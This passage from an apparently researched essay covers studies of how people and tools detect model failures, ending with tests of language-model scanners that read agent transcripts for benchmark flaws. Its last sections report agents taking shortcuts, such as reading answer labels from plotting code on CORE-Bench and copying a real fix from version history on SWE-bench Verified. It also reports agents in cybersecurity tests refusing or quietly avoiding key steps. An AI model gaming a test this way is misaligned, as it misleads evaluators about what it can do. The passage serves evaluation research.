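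This shows convincingly that part of the problem lies in reading the explanations, but it doesn't give researchers a usable detector. The signal was unknown only in that nobody described it to the classifier in words. The classifier was trained on 140 models whose faults Cardozo and colleagues had labelled, and each test used the same planted signal as the training. Someone with a single model and no idea what is wrong with it has no such examples.

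### Describing where a model fails

A researcher with no particular suspicion can look for what the model's mistakes have in common, as the radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains did. Slice-discovery algorithms are meant to make this easier by grouping the mistakes first. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people drew correct conclusions from such groups.

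The experiment tested two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot. Both represent each picture as an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar pictures have similar lists. They then fit a mixture model, which treats the pictures as coming from several overlapping clusters and estimates where each cluster lies. An ordinary mixture model would group pictures only by appearance, but Domino and PlaneSpot also use the performance of the model being inspected, so they tend to group pictures that look alike and lead to similar errors.

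Domino combines embeddings from CLIP, a separate model trained on images and their captions, with the true labels and the predictions of the model under test. It returns the clusters in which the predictions differ most from the labels. PlaneSpot uses the tested model's own internal activations and its confidence, and ranks clusters by the error rate multiplied by the number of errors. A cluster with 40 errors in 50 pictures would score 0.8 × 40 = 32, and one with 60 errors in 200 pictures would score 0.3 × 60 = 18. Neither algorithm needs metadata such as the hospital or the weather. They don't name their clusters, so the user has to look at the pictures in each one and work out what they share.

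Fifteen computer science students looked for failures in a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. Nobody had planted faults in the model. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 pictures, with every picture in a set containing the same object, such as a giraffe or a pair of skis. Some sets came from the algorithms and others were random samples of the model's mistakes, but the students did not know which were which. For each set, they wrote down a group of pictures on which they thought the model did badly, which gave 180 hypotheses.

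Johnson and colleagues counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the described group was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. For example, if the model found the skis in 74 per cent of all ski pictures but in 50 per cent of pictures of water-skiing, the 24-point gap would make "water-skiing" correct. Because sorting every picture by hand for 180 descriptions would have taken too long, the researchers had CLIP rank the pictures by how well they matched each description, then went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that actually matched. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the hypotheses.

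| Source of the 20 pictures | Correct hypotheses | Pictures that fitted the description, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. The test may have favoured Domino, because CLIP both supplied its embeddings and chose the pictures for checking. The model found the broccoli in 58 per cent of all broccoli pictures but in 88 per cent of the hundred that CLIP ranked as the best matches for "a photo of broccoli", probably because broccoli is easier to see in those. The researchers tried to offset this bias in CLIP's rankings by using CLIP to choose the comparison pictures as well, and Domino stayed ahead when they changed the method.

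Students found the algorithms' sets easier to describe than the random ones, but their hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when a set was easy to describe. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted the description, 60 per cent of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 per cent across all the algorithms' sets. PlaneSpot's sets were as coherent as Domino's but led to many more wrong hypotheses.

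The likely reason is that the algorithms look for mistakes. Suppose 200 pictures show giraffes with zebras, and the model misses the giraffe in 40 of them, the same 20 per cent as for giraffes in general. If an algorithm filled a set with 20 of those 40 pictures, the viewer would conclude that zebras confuse the model, because the 160 pictures in which the model found the giraffe would not be on the screen. A team that believed this hypothesis might waste weeks collecting pictures of zebras.

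Viewers also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each set of pictures. All three gave the same description for only 25 per cent of the algorithms' sets, and they gave three different descriptions for 30 per cent. The description of a failure therefore depends partly on the viewer, even when an algorithm has chosen the pictures.

### Finding more mistakes or more kinds of mistake

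Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023), in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, tested a more traditional display. They asked 20 employees of a large technology company to find mistakes that two vision models had made on 40 minutes of video from a building site. Ten participants had a search tool that filtered frames by written queries. The other ten also had a timeline of the models' scores through the video and a scatterplot that compared two models frame by frame. If one model detected a worker in a frame and the other did not, at least one was wrong, and the frame appeared on the scatterplot as an outlier that the user could click.

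Participants had 20 minutes for each model. The researchers sorted the mistakes by likely cause into 11 kinds, such as motion blur or poor light, and reported averages for each kind. From these one can work out what a typical participant found:

| Task | Mistakes found, search only | Mistakes found, with charts | Kinds found, search only | Kinds found, with charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a worker's size in the frame | 7.0 | 22.3 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
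| Detecting workers | 15.9 | 35.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 |

The charts doubled or tripled the number of mistakes people found, but increased the number of kinds of mistake by only about half. Neighbouring video frames look alike, so once participants spotted trouble on the timeline, they could collect a run of similar mistakes in seconds. These are useful to somebody who wants more training pictures, but after the first few they add little to what somebody can learn about what is wrong with a model.

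Even so, finding two more kinds of mistake in 20 minutes is a worthwhile gain. Song and colleagues report that participants with charts found some rare kinds of mistake that the others missed, and suggest that the scatterplot helped with these. They tested the two charts only as a pair, so the scatterplot's contribution is unknown. They report no significance test for the mistakes, and with ten people in each group, a few keen participants could account for much of the difference. A researcher was available to help with queries, which made the comparison fairer to the people who had only the search tool.

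### A list of things to test

The charts help people see mistakes a model has already made on existing data, whereas CheckList, a method for testing language models, prompts people to write new examples. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). CheckList consists of a list of abilities a language model should have, such as handling negation or people's names, and software that produces many test sentences from a template. For example, if a model classifies two questions about Anna as having the same meaning, changing "Anna" to "Maria" in both should not change the classification.

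Eighteen people with experience of language models spent about two hours testing a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. Those who worked without help found an average of 2.2 serious faults. A second group, who received the list of abilities but no template software, found 5.5, and a third group, who received both, found 6.2.

The software let people try about 200 examples per test instead of about five, but on average it helped them find less than one additional serious fault. Most of the benefit came from the list, which people could have used on paper. This suggests that, as with the hypothesis-only test, people mainly needed to know what to try. The groups were small and participants rated the seriousness of their own findings, so the exact figures matter less than the large gap between working with and without the list.

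### Charts that people explained away

Experienced users can also see evidence of a fault on a chart and fail to recognise it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists work with a census dataset and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant used one of two popular tools. One, SHAP, divides a prediction among the input features according to how much each contributed. The other trains a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the user can inspect the curves one at a time.

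The researchers had planted several common problems in the data. In one, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the dataset. This imitates filling in missing values with the average. The model learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to be well paid, and the effect of age spiked sharply at 38.

A spike at a single age should make a data scientist suspicious, since people don't become rich at 38 and poor again at 39. But some participants came up with reasons why an odd pattern might be real, or trusted the chart because it came from a well-known tool. In the sessions and in a later survey of 197 data scientists, few people could accurately describe what the charts showed. The tool had shown them the fault, but their chance of recognising it, *s* in the sampling formula, remained low.

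The study had no group without tools, so it can't show whether people did worse with the charts than they would have with a plain table. But its results make it risky to assume that people noticed a fault because a popular tool displayed it.

### A gorilla in the step counts

In all these studies the experimenters decided what participants would see. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) let participants choose what to look at and varied their reason for examining the data. They gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people. Plotting one variable against the other produced a picture of a gorilla waving.

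One group had to test three hypotheses, including one that men and women differed in their average number of steps, and then say what else they could conclude. These students could settle all three hypotheses with statistical tests, without plotting the data. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data. Five of the 19 students with hypotheses found the gorilla (26 per cent), compared with nine of the 14 without (64 per cent).

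Yanai and Lercher write that students without a hypothesis were "almost *five* times more likely" to find the gorilla. Their figure of 4.8 is an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding it in one group divided by the odds in the other. The ratio of probabilities is about 2.4. The result is only just statistically significant (*P* = 0.034) and comes from 33 people.

In Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, Wagenmakers and Gronau reanalysed the figures. They calculated that the data were about six times as likely if having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla as they would be if it had no effect. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then put the chance of an effect at about 86 per cent. They found the idea plausible but the evidence modest, and hoped for a larger experiment, which nobody seems to have published.

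The groups may also have differed in other ways. According to *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), a blog post that reproduces the instructions, 119 students received the hypotheses and 45 did not. If these numbers are right, the published comparison covers about 16 per cent of one group and 31 per cent of the other, and the students who finished may not have been typical. According to the post, the second group were also told to examine the data "appropriately" and asked what they noticed, which is a hint to look. The first group had to run three tests before the open question, so they may have missed the gorilla because they were tired or short of time.

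Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, objected to the experiment itself. They compared it to a magician distracting people and then revealing what they missed. They argued that a gorilla is as irrelevant to health data as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist. They also denied that anyone can explore data without a hypothesis. In their view, every statistical or computational tool is a kind of net, and choosing one implies a guess about what there is to catch.

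Yanai and Lercher replied in *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021) that they had meant the hypotheses to distract people, since they wanted to find out whether hypotheses do that. The gorilla was only a way to record whether a student had plotted the data. They thought their critics had stretched the word "hypothesis" to cover any expectation at all. The critics repeated in *Data bias* (2021) that data become meaningful only in response to a question.

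Yanai and Lercher make the stronger argument about the design. Plotting two columns is a basic step that can reveal outliers, separate clusters or a faulty sensor, and a student who skips it will miss those as well as the gorilla. But the comparison of tools to nets is fair. The gorilla is visible in a scatterplot of steps against body mass index, but even the most open-minded student would not see it in a histogram of either column.

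Drawing the right plot isn't always enough either. *Your AI can't see gorillas* gave the data to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two AI models that newer ones have since replaced. Both drew the scatterplot, then described averages and correlations without mentioning its odd shape. When shown an image of the plot, both noticed an artificial pattern, but neither recognised the gorilla. The test was one informal conversation with each model.

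### From a short session to years of research

A suspicion can help someone find the fault they suspect while making them less likely to notice any other. The gorilla experiment is therefore consistent with the dog-breed study, where people did better when they knew what might be wrong. CheckList's list of abilities reduces the risk of missing other faults by giving people many possible faults to look for at once, though it can't include a fault its makers never thought of.

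These experiments are good evidence that a display can change what people find and can lead them to believe in failures that don't exist. They are weaker evidence about how much particular tools changed the history of machine learning. Participants who have to judge a model or look for its mistakes know that something may be wrong and already have the tool open, while people doing ordinary research may not look at all. An experiment could therefore exaggerate the benefit of a tool that most researchers would never have opened.

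Using students and short sessions probably biases the results the other way. A student who sees 20 photographs for a few minutes has no experience of how the data was collected. Someone who has worked with a dataset for months may know which hospital used which scanner, and experts can recognise things that students can't. The students could describe giraffes and broccoli without special knowledge, but most of them would have understood little from a slice of X-rays.

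Planted faults are also stronger and simpler than many real ones, so they should be easier to find. The dog-breed models switched their answer more than 85 per cent of the time when the signal appeared, while a real model may rely only slightly on a tag and also use the right features. If people miss a strong fault even with a tool, they will probably miss weaker ones too, but finding a planted fault is weaker evidence that they would find a real one.

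Session length matters most for detection lags. Suppose a person has a 10 per cent chance of finding a certain fault in one session without a tool and a 20 per cent chance with it. An experiment that gave each participant one session would show that the tool doubles the number of discoveries. But if researchers hold 20 independent sessions over several years, the chance that somebody finds the fault is 88 per cent without the tool and 99 per cent with it. The tool would mainly make the discovery earlier, moving it from the tenth session to the fifth on average. But if the chance without the tool is zero, nobody will find the fault without it, however many sessions they hold. A single session cannot easily distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of 1 or 2 per cent, and over several years that small difference could decide whether anyone finds the fault.

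## Field studies: what practitioners look at in ordinary work

At work, people decide for themselves whether to look at data. Most researchers who study what they do have interviewed them rather than watched them. Interviews are good for learning about people's habits and the reasons they give for them, but they can't reveal a failure that the interviewee never noticed.

### Dots and novels

Students may learn early to work with data without looking at it closely. For *Data Vision* (2020), Passi and Jackson observed two kinds of teaching at an American university. One of them spent four months in 2014 as one of about 80 students in a graduate machine learning class. In spring 2015 they observed three two-hour workshops where nine to thirteen students learned to analyse literature by computer.

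The machine learning class practised clustering, or sorting similar items into groups, on eight dots on a graph. The students merged the closest dots into pairs, then the closest pairs into larger groups, until one group held all eight. Nobody told the students what the dots stood for, and they didn't ask. This made the method easy to follow, and the method works on anything that someone has turned into points. But students who practise only on dots like these never have to check whether a data point is wrong.

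In the workshops, students wrote a short program to extract the dialogue from 131 English Gothic novels. It cut the text at every quotation mark and treated every second piece as speech. In the first novel they tried, it found a single quotation mark. The students assumed the program had failed, but when they scrolled through the file they saw that the novel didn't use quotation marks. The one the program found was a scanning error. Some of the other novels marked speech with hyphens, which could also mark unfinished sentences.

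When the students ran the program, which split each novel at its quotation marks, almost half the novels had an odd number of pieces. The students took these for errors because quotation marks come in pairs. After opening several files, they realised that four marks cut a text into five pieces, so the novels with an even number of pieces were the suspicious ones instead. They opened some of those novels and found more scanning errors and formatting problems.

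The count helped the students choose which files to open, but it could not catch every problem. A novel that marks all its speech with hyphens would pass because, with no quotation marks to split it, it counts as one piece, which is an odd number. The workshops ended without a reliable program. Passi and Jackson, who build on Goodwin's idea of professional vision, conclude that analysts need judgement about particular data as well as formal methods. One class and three workshops are too few to show how common either kind of teaching is.

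### Data work and prestige

Practitioners in a larger study described their training in similar terms. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who build AI systems in India, the United States and four African countries. All worked in fields where mistakes can do serious harm, such as cancer detection and road safety. The pandemic prevented the researchers from watching people at work, so they interviewed each person for about 75 minutes by video or phone in mid-2020.

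The researchers asked about data cascades, their term for a series of harmful effects that starts with a problem in the data and grows as the project goes on. Ninety-two per cent of the interviewees had experienced at least one, and 45 per cent described two or more. In one case, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use when the images had small specks of dust on them. In another, patrollers told a team that its predictions of where poachers would strike were wrong, and the team then learned that its data left out most of the poaching attacks.

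A data viewer would probably not have prevented either failure. The training images of eyes had no dust on them, and the patrollers knew about the attacks that were missing from the files.

Some cascades took two or three years to appear, mostly where cameras, sensors or their surroundings had changed. Only part of that time counts as detection lag. If the wind moves a traffic camera two years after installation, nobody could have noticed the bad pictures before then, although the model depended on a fixed camera from the start.

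Interviewees said that work on models led to publications, which led to jobs. Improvements to data were hard to track and earned little recognition. Clients expected impressive results quickly, so some practitioners tuned their models for demonstrations. University courses relied on small, clean datasets and rarely taught students how to collect or repair data.

Practitioners also had few ways to notice a data problem directly, and usually relied on accuracy or another aggregate score for the whole system. They found problems caused by poor documentation mainly when somebody happened to review individual examples. A few practitioners monitored their incoming data consistently, often one example at a time.

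### Failures that users notice first

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten companies and then surveyed 267 practitioners. They asked about fairness problems, where a system performs differently for different groups in ways people may consider undesirable. Interviewees often said their teams learned of serious problems from customer complaints or the press. One software engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51 per cent said it was at least "very" accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release, despite running user studies.

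The interviews may overstate the role of the press, because the researchers deliberately approached teams whose products had received bad publicity. Other people declined to take part because they feared their company's name would leak.

Teams also missed problems because they did not know which groups to check, or had no record of which users belonged to those groups. One developer's image-captioning system kept misidentifying famous people from certain countries. Customers complained, but nobody on the team knew what these celebrities looked like, so the team struggled to add the right pictures. The same developer said a carefully designed test set had revealed that the system often labelled female doctors as nurses.

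Among survey respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80 per cent suspected they might have missed some. This is about as close as a survey can get to unnoticed failures, but it doesn't show how many there are or what they look like.

Complaints would be more useful if developers collected them systematically. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, built a tool called Deblinder that groups written reports of a model's mistakes. They interviewed ten practitioners, eight of them doctoral students, and watched them use the tool. Nine had encountered systematic errors in their own models. One had built a hand tracker that failed near the edge of the image, apparently because most hands in the data were in the middle. Another, who worked on self-driving cars, said their team looked for such patterns manually,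 "usually after the fact".

The practitioners did not say that users had told them about these errors. For the reports in Deblinder, the researchers paid online workers, rather than ordinary users, to describe pictures that a model for detecting eyeglasses had already got wrong. The model was more than 99 per cent accurate overall, but from 163 reports, seven of the ten practitioners suspected that it had trouble with thin, clear or rimless frames. Retraining the model with extra pictures of the kinds practitioners had named generally improved it more than retraining it with a similar number of ordinary pictures.

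Such reports can help developers if users write them, but users can report only the mistakes they recognise. A traveller can see that a camera has overlooked their glasses, but few patients could tell that a model had misread their X-ray.

### Why inspection tools stay closed

For *Symphony*, Bäuerle, Maher and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine Apple employees in seven sessions, including engineers, designers and researchers. All nine thought that tools for inspecting data and models could improve their products, yet several worked largely without them. One said "we basically have no tools", and another looked through icons in an ordinary file explorer.

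Many tools required people to convert their data to a special format and open a separate program. One participant would not use a tool right away if it took longer than five or ten minutes. Five participants said they didn't use such tools because they weren't available in the software they worked in. For many data scientists, that is a notebook, a document that combines code with its results.

Findings also often failed to reach colleagues. Designers might have no access to the data or the model's results, and one participant complained of being left out of discussions until something went wrong. Bäuerle and colleagues cite similar earlier findings from Andrea Batch and Niklas Elmqvist (2018) on how little analysts use interactive charts in notebooks, and from studies led by Mary Beth Kery and Andrew Head on how hard notebooks are to share.

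Three Apple teams each spent an hour trying Symphony, a tool that displays data inside a notebook, on their own projects. One team had collected screenshots of icons automatically. The participant from that team expected some duplicates but believed that the team's procedures kept them from appearing in both the training and test sets. Symphony grouped similar icons, and when the participant split the groups by set, they found many icons in both. The participant said the team "were cheating learning on samples we test for". They also noticed a group of PNG images in the test set, although the training set contained only JPEGs.

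This is good evidence that Symphony helped, because the participant used it to find duplicates that were already there. The participant had previously browsed icons in a file explorer, which was unlikely to reveal them. A short script could have found exact copies, but someone who trusted the team's procedures had little reason to write one. Bäuerle and colleagues do not report how long the duplicates had been there.

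### Weak evidence that the tools help

Practitioners might also avoid inspection tools because they doubt that the tools are worth the effort. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, reviewed 52 papers on interactive visualisation for machine learning, including one on the What-If Tool. They started with 414 papers and kept those that presented a tool for improving some part of a model or its data, then analysed a sample of these in detail.

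Most of the tools had been tested by only a few people. When researchers consulted experts about what a tool should do, they spoke to between two and twenty, and in three papers the experts included the researchers themselves. In several papers, the same experts helped design a tool and then judged it. Many demonstrations used familiar datasets such as CIFAR-10, where a tool may only show what people already know.

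| Evidence in the paper | Number of papers, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| A case study or worked example | 52 |
| Users' opinions of the tool | 34 |
| A measurement of how well users performed | 8 |
| A change that someone actually made after using the tool | 27 |
| A change made by an expert, not just by the paper's authors | 15 |
| The effect of a change on the model or the wider project | 19 |

All 52 papers gave an example of the tool being useful, but more than 60 per cent gave no concrete evidence that it had improved anything. The papers generally did not report how the examples were chosen, so a reader can't tell how often the tools help.

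The tools may work better than these papers can prove, but an engineer would have had little evidence for deciding whether setting one up was worth an afternoon.

### Errors that give no warning

People who do open a tool can still make mistakes that it doesn't reveal. *How Wrangling Tools Shape Wrangling* (He, Rezig and colleagues, 2026) is a study of wrangling, the work of cleaning and rearranging data before use. The researchers recruited 40 freelancers with an average of 5.5 years of experience and gave each person one of four tools. The participants cleaned a dataset of video-game ratings and another of used cars, thinking aloud while the researchers recorded their screens.

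This was a remote laboratory study with set tasks, so it can't establish what people do on an ordinary day. But unlike interviews, it let the researchers see mistakes that the participants missed.

| Tool | How users see the data | Mistakes that can pass without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Excel (spreadsheet) | Directly, in cells | Leaving unfinished working steps in a part of the sheet that is off the screen |
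| Jupyter (notebook) | Only when their code displays it | Changing a displayed copy and assuming that the stored data has changed |
| OpenRefine (data-cleaning program) | In a table, with summaries of columns | Running an operation that affects no records, or mistaking a filter for a deletion |
| ChatGPT | In previews and written summaries | Accepting a change that they did not ask for or that is wrong |

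Jupyter and Excel usually stop with an error message when a user types an invalid command, but not when a valid command does something the user didn't intend. In Jupyter, for example, a command can display a table without its incomplete rows while leaving those rows in the stored data. The user may see the clean table and then train a model on the stored data.

Visible problems also drew attention away from others. One Excel user started with a column that had many obvious gaps instead of checking the columns in turn. Another tried to fill in some missing values, ran into a formula error and deleted every column with visible gaps. This made the sheet look tidy but removed good data along with the bad. In OpenRefine, people often went straight to prominent functions, such as clustering similar entries, whether or not they suited the task.

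People who used ChatGPT reported little frustration, and some felt confident in its summaries, but their results were not reliably good. None of the four tools had a consistent advantage. He and colleagues conclude that a tool influences how people work but doesn't determine how well they do. The groups were small, and many participants using other tools also asked an AI model for help, which would have made any differences between the groups harder to see.

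### Learning what counts as a failure

Users of all these tools have to decide what to treat as an error, and sometimes they can't do so until they have read some examples. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) describes EvalGen, an interface for evaluating language model outputs. Users grade some of the outputs, and EvalGen selects automatic checks that agree with their grades. These checks may be short programs or instructions to another language model.

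Shankar reports a problem called criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what their criteria are. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so people could not have listed all their criteria beforehand.

Suppose a shop owner checks product descriptions for accuracy and length. After reading twenty, the owner notices that several end by telling customers to hurry, and decides this is unacceptable. The owner then has to add a rule and grade those twenty again. Someone who looked only at the pass rates for accuracy and length would have missed the pushy endings.

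This also makes detection lag harder to define. The endings were there from the first description, but nobody considered them a failure until the owner had read enough of them to object.

### Incentives or tools

The main rival explanation for long detection lags is that people had adequate tools but no good reason to use them. Plenty of evidence supports this. Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees gained more from working on models than on data. In Holstein and colleagues' survey, 21 per cent of respondents said their team gave fairness at least "a lot" of priority, while 36 per cent said it gave fairness none. Their interviewees often worked on fairness in their own time. Poor incentives could also explain why nobody published a check of ImageNet's labels for years, even though one would have cost a few thousand dollars.

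But people with strong motives missed failures too. Sambasivan and colleagues describe their interviewees as deeply committed to the communities they served, and nearly all of them had experienced a data cascade. Apple's accessibility team cared enough about duplicates to have procedures against them. These people lacked a useful measurement, knowledge of the subject or a view that showed the two halves of the dataset together. Even having a tool open may not be enough. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists explained away an odd spike on a chart.

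Incentives and tools also affect each other. Someone with ten spare minutes will use a tool that takes five minutes to set up but not one that takes two hours. A larger reward for finding faults might persuade them to spend the two hours, but a simpler tool might make that reward unnecessary. A field that gives more credit for models than for data will probably build fewer good tools for inspecting data.

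The Symphony trial comes close to separating the two explanations. The researchers did not change how Apple rewarded its staff. They supplied a notebook with the team's data already loaded, and the participant found the duplicates within an hour. However, the researchers had also arranged for someone to spend that hour looking at data, which might not have happened otherwise.

A better test would randomly split teams into two equal groups and give each team an hour to inspect its own data, with one group using the new tool and the other using whatever it normally uses. A third group could receive the tool without the hour, and usage logs would show how many people opened it anyway.

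## Tests of automated transcript readers

Evaluation runs can use 100 million to a billion tokens per task, as Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about two and a half working years to read 100 million tokens. Evaluators therefore leave most of the reading to language models, and several groups have tested what those models find and miss.

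### From a question to a scanner

Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the steps in Inspect Scout on 1,247 transcripts from cybersecurity tests. They first asked whether they could trust the scores, which were lower than expected. When they read some of the low-scoring transcripts by hand, they found agents that had declined key steps as too dangerous or had stopped halfway. They then narrowed the question to how many attempts had failed because the model refused.

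The researchers' first scanner searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. They then wrote a rubric, a set of grading rules, with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal with some progress, avoiding the task without saying so, and never attempting it. The scanner prompts a language model with the rubric and a transcript to return a category and an explanation that cites particular messages. In early trials the model sometimes carried on with the security task instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers had to revise the prompt.

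Researchers then have to compare the scanner's verdicts with labels from people. They must include transcripts the scanner did not flag, or they won't learn what it missed. Dubois and colleagues also advise hiding the scanner's verdicts from the labellers. In their example, a low score made researchers suspicious and they found the refusals by reading transcripts themselves, so they used the scanner to count them.

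Docent works in a similar way. The user describes a behaviour loosely, and Docent turns the description into a detailed rubric. This is hard, according to the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, because people disagree about what counts as a behaviour such as sycophancy. A model then applies the rubric to each transcript separately, and another step groups the results. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the model looks for attempts to open files that don't exist and sorts them by cause.

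Transluce tried Docent on GPT-4o's transcripts from InterCode, a benchmark that evaluators use to assess the risk of AI cyberattacks, and found that the agent was calling software packages that the test environment lacked. Adding the packages raised the share of tasks solved from 68.6 to 78 per cent and removed about 30 per cent of the failures, so their absence had caused a large error in a measure of risk. A plain search for the error message "command not found" might also have revealed the problem, so the example is stronger evidence for reading transcripts than for needing a language model to read them.

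### Four scanners against human graders

Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four kinds of benchmark flaw. Ground truth access means the agent can reach the answer without doing the task. In a tool failure, missing software or a broken website makes the agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Answer format ambiguity means the instructions leave out details such as units or rounding, so the scoring program may reject a correct answer. A task is vulnerable to guessing when it has few plausible answers.

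The researchers improved their prompts on one set of transcripts and kept another set aside for the final test. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran all four scanners with the same prompts. Five people graded transcripts from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no evidence of a flaw, 1 a possible flaw, 2 a clear flaw that didn't seem to affect the result, and 3 a flaw that changed whether the agent passed. The scanners used the same scale, and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flag.

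Because the flaws were rare, a random sample would have contained too few of them. The researchers aimed to grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark for each flaw, then weighted the results to correct for the oversampling of flagged transcripts. If a scanner flagged 100 of 500 transcripts, each graded flagged transcript would count as four and each graded unflagged one as 16. People reviewed 742 transcripts from the test set in total.

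Sensitivity is the share of flawed transcripts that a scanner flags, and specificity is the share of sound ones that it leaves alone. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity, and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

| Flaw | Scanning model | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
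| Guessing | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Guessing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Ground truth access | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Ground truth access | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Answer format ambiguity | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Answer format ambiguity | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Tool failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

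GPT-5.4's guessing scanner and Claude Sonnet 4.6's tool-failure scanner were both 87 per cent accurate, but the first had a precision of 0.62 and an F1 of 0.74, while the second had a precision of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.14. Tool failures were so rare that a scanner could miss most of them and still classify most transcripts correctly.

Many of the mistakes came from missing context about how a benchmark was meant to work. CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, deliberately leaves out software packages because installing them is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often flagged the missing packages as tool failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly treated the omissions as intentional. In a later version of the customer-service test tau-bench, GPT-5.4 flagged an ordinary message giving an order number as a leak of privileged information. The transcripts used to develop the scanners had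 included no customer conversations.

Some of these figures are very uncertain. The graders confirmed only ten tool failures, so GPT-5.4's sensitivity of 0.74 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1. Contrary to Dubois and colleagues' advice, the graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have influenced their grades and inflated the measured agreement. Mohl and colleagues did little tuning beyond editing prompts by hand, and they expect more focused work to produce better scanners.

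### Answers in the plotting code

The scanners also found flaws in CORE-Bench that, as far as Mohl and colleagues know, nobody had reported. One task asked the agent to run three programs and read the labels of the orange and blue lines from the final chart. GPT-5.4 opened the plotting program, found the labels in the code and submitted them without running anything. Other tasks asked for answers the agent could guess, such as a colour or the name of an axis. In some cases models reported a *p*-value as "<0.05" because scientific papers so often do.

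Both flaws made scores too high, but the same benchmark could also make scores too low. When the expected answer was "blue", the scoring program rejected "light blue" and the numerical code for a matching colour.

CORE-Bench dates from 2024, so the labels had been in the plotting code for about two years. Anyone who read that code alongside the question could have seen the problem without a scanner or an agent. The discovery still came through the scanner, which picked out the transcripts where an agent had taken the shortcut and quoted the lines of code that revealed the answer.

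In SWE-bench Verified, the scanners found the known loophole in which agents look up the real fix in a project's version history. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had copied one such fix along with the original programmer's comments. Some task descriptions revealed the fix by stating which files to change and how.

### False alarms and missed cases

Suppose GPT-5.4's scanner for ground truth access reads 1,000 transcripts, of which 50 really have the flaw. With a sensitivity of 0.70, it flags 35 of the 50 and misses 15. With a specificity of 0.84, it also flags 16 per cent of the 950 sound transcripts, or 152. A person who checks all 187 flags will find that fewer than one in five is real. (In Mohl and colleagues' test the share was 39 per cent, because the flaw was more common there.)

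The number of false alarms depends mainly on how many sound transcripts the scanner reads, so it grows quickly when a failure is rare:

| Scanning model | Transcripts, 50 of them flawed | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 35 | 152 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10,000 | 35 | 1,592 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000 | 21 | 48 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10,000 | 21 | 498 | 29 |

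With 10,000 transcripts, about one in 46 of GPT-5.4's flags is real. Someone reading at random would find one real case in every 200 transcripts, and would have to read each one in full instead of following a link to the suspicious message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would raise less than a third as many false alarms but miss 29 of the 50 cases. A team with time to check flags should probably prefer GPT-5.4 for this flaw, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but never sees a missed case.

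Missed cases matter most when an evaluator wants to declare a benchmark free of flaws. The sampling formula applies here, with the scanner's sensitivity as *s*. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a scanner that catches half of all real cases must read about 120 transcripts without a confirmed flaw before an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of transcripts are flawed. Lowering that limit to 0.5 per cent requires about 1,200 transcripts.

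These numbers assume that the scanner is equally likely to catch every case. But a scanner might miss every answer in the version history even if it catches all those left in files. Reading another thousand transcripts would then increase confidence without adding any information about the version history. The result would also apply to only one kind of flaw, and only to the agents that produced the transcripts. "We scanned 120 transcripts for leaked answers and confirmed none" is a useful statement, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is sound.

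### Reading the task files instead

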